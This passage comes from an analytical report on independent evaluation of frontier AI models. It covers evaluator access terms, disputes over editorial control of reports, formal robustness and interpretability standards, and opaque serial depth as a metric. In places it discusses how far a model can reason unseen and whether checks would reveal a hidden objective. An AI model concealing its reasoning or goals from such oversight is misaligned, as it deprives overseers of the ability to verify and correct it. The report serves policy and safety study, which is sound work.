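Goodfire's work is the closest to Seth and Sankarapu's pilot. Goodfire will publish findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the announced terms include no fixed floors or independent reproduction. The work may produce useful science without giving a certifying body a result it could compare with another developer's.

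Critics object that the access is narrower than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment has a narrower scope than METR had proposed, and that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. It also criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. This matters for standardisation, since two assessors could reach different conclusions simply because they saw different things.

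### Who decides what to publish

Seth and Sankarapu want the verifier to publish the thresholds, the record of its work and a verdict of reproduced, partly reproduced or not reproduced. A published success would mean much less if developers could suppress failures.

Negotiations in October 2026 showed that this condition may be difficult to meet. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' publications. One person said that Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

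Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before have control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions.

The same fact about a model can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A model's depth, for example, reveals something about its design and also limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it out. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, offers a partial solution. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its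 conclusions.

Pressure on evaluators can also be less direct. In their report on the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research said that OpenAI's feedback had led them to change the structure, emphasis and tone. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been lost. They also said that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings.

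A standard report could reduce this pressure by fixing in advance what the verifier must publish, such as the claim, the version of the test set, each score with its uncertainty, the verdict and the subject of any redaction. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing that a federal clearinghouse funded by industry fees accredit auditors and assign them to developers. An auditor would then have less reason to fear losing the next contract. But the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked the terms might stay out.

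### What formal standards cover

Existing international standards cover only part of what a structural report would need. ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks, meaning whether their performance holds up when the inputs change. Its first part, from 2021, gives an overview of methods, and its second, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling.

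For example, a network with one input *x* might output ReLU(2*x* − 1) and approve an application if the output is above 0.5. If *x* can vary from 0.9 to 1.1, then 2*x* − 1 varies from 0.8 to 1.2, and so does the output, so no input in that range can change the decision. An evaluator can prove this absence claim from the weights, without trying every input. Such proofs become much harder for large networks, and the set of all rewordings of a prompt is not a simple numerical range. They also concern only the network's outputs, so they would not reveal a hidden objective.

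In Europe, the standards committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 develops standards to support the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. One of these rules, Article 14, requires that human overseers can interpret a system's output correctly. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be and no method for checking it. A developer could offer a picture of which words the model attended to, even if it explained little. A technical standard could specify a better test.

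In the United States, NIST has published a general framework for managing AI risk and a companion profile for generative AI. Seth and Sankarapu classify both as relying on behavioural evidence. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, calls for enough technical access to assess the property in question but does not prescribe internal measurements. It remains uncertain whether any draft in preparation at JTC 21, ISO or NIST includes an internal-state or depth metric.

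Opaque serial depth would probably be easier to standardise than a probe score, because it doesn't require agreement on test data. A standards body would still have to choose between the two published definitions and decide how an outsider could check the figure when the developer keeps the design secret.
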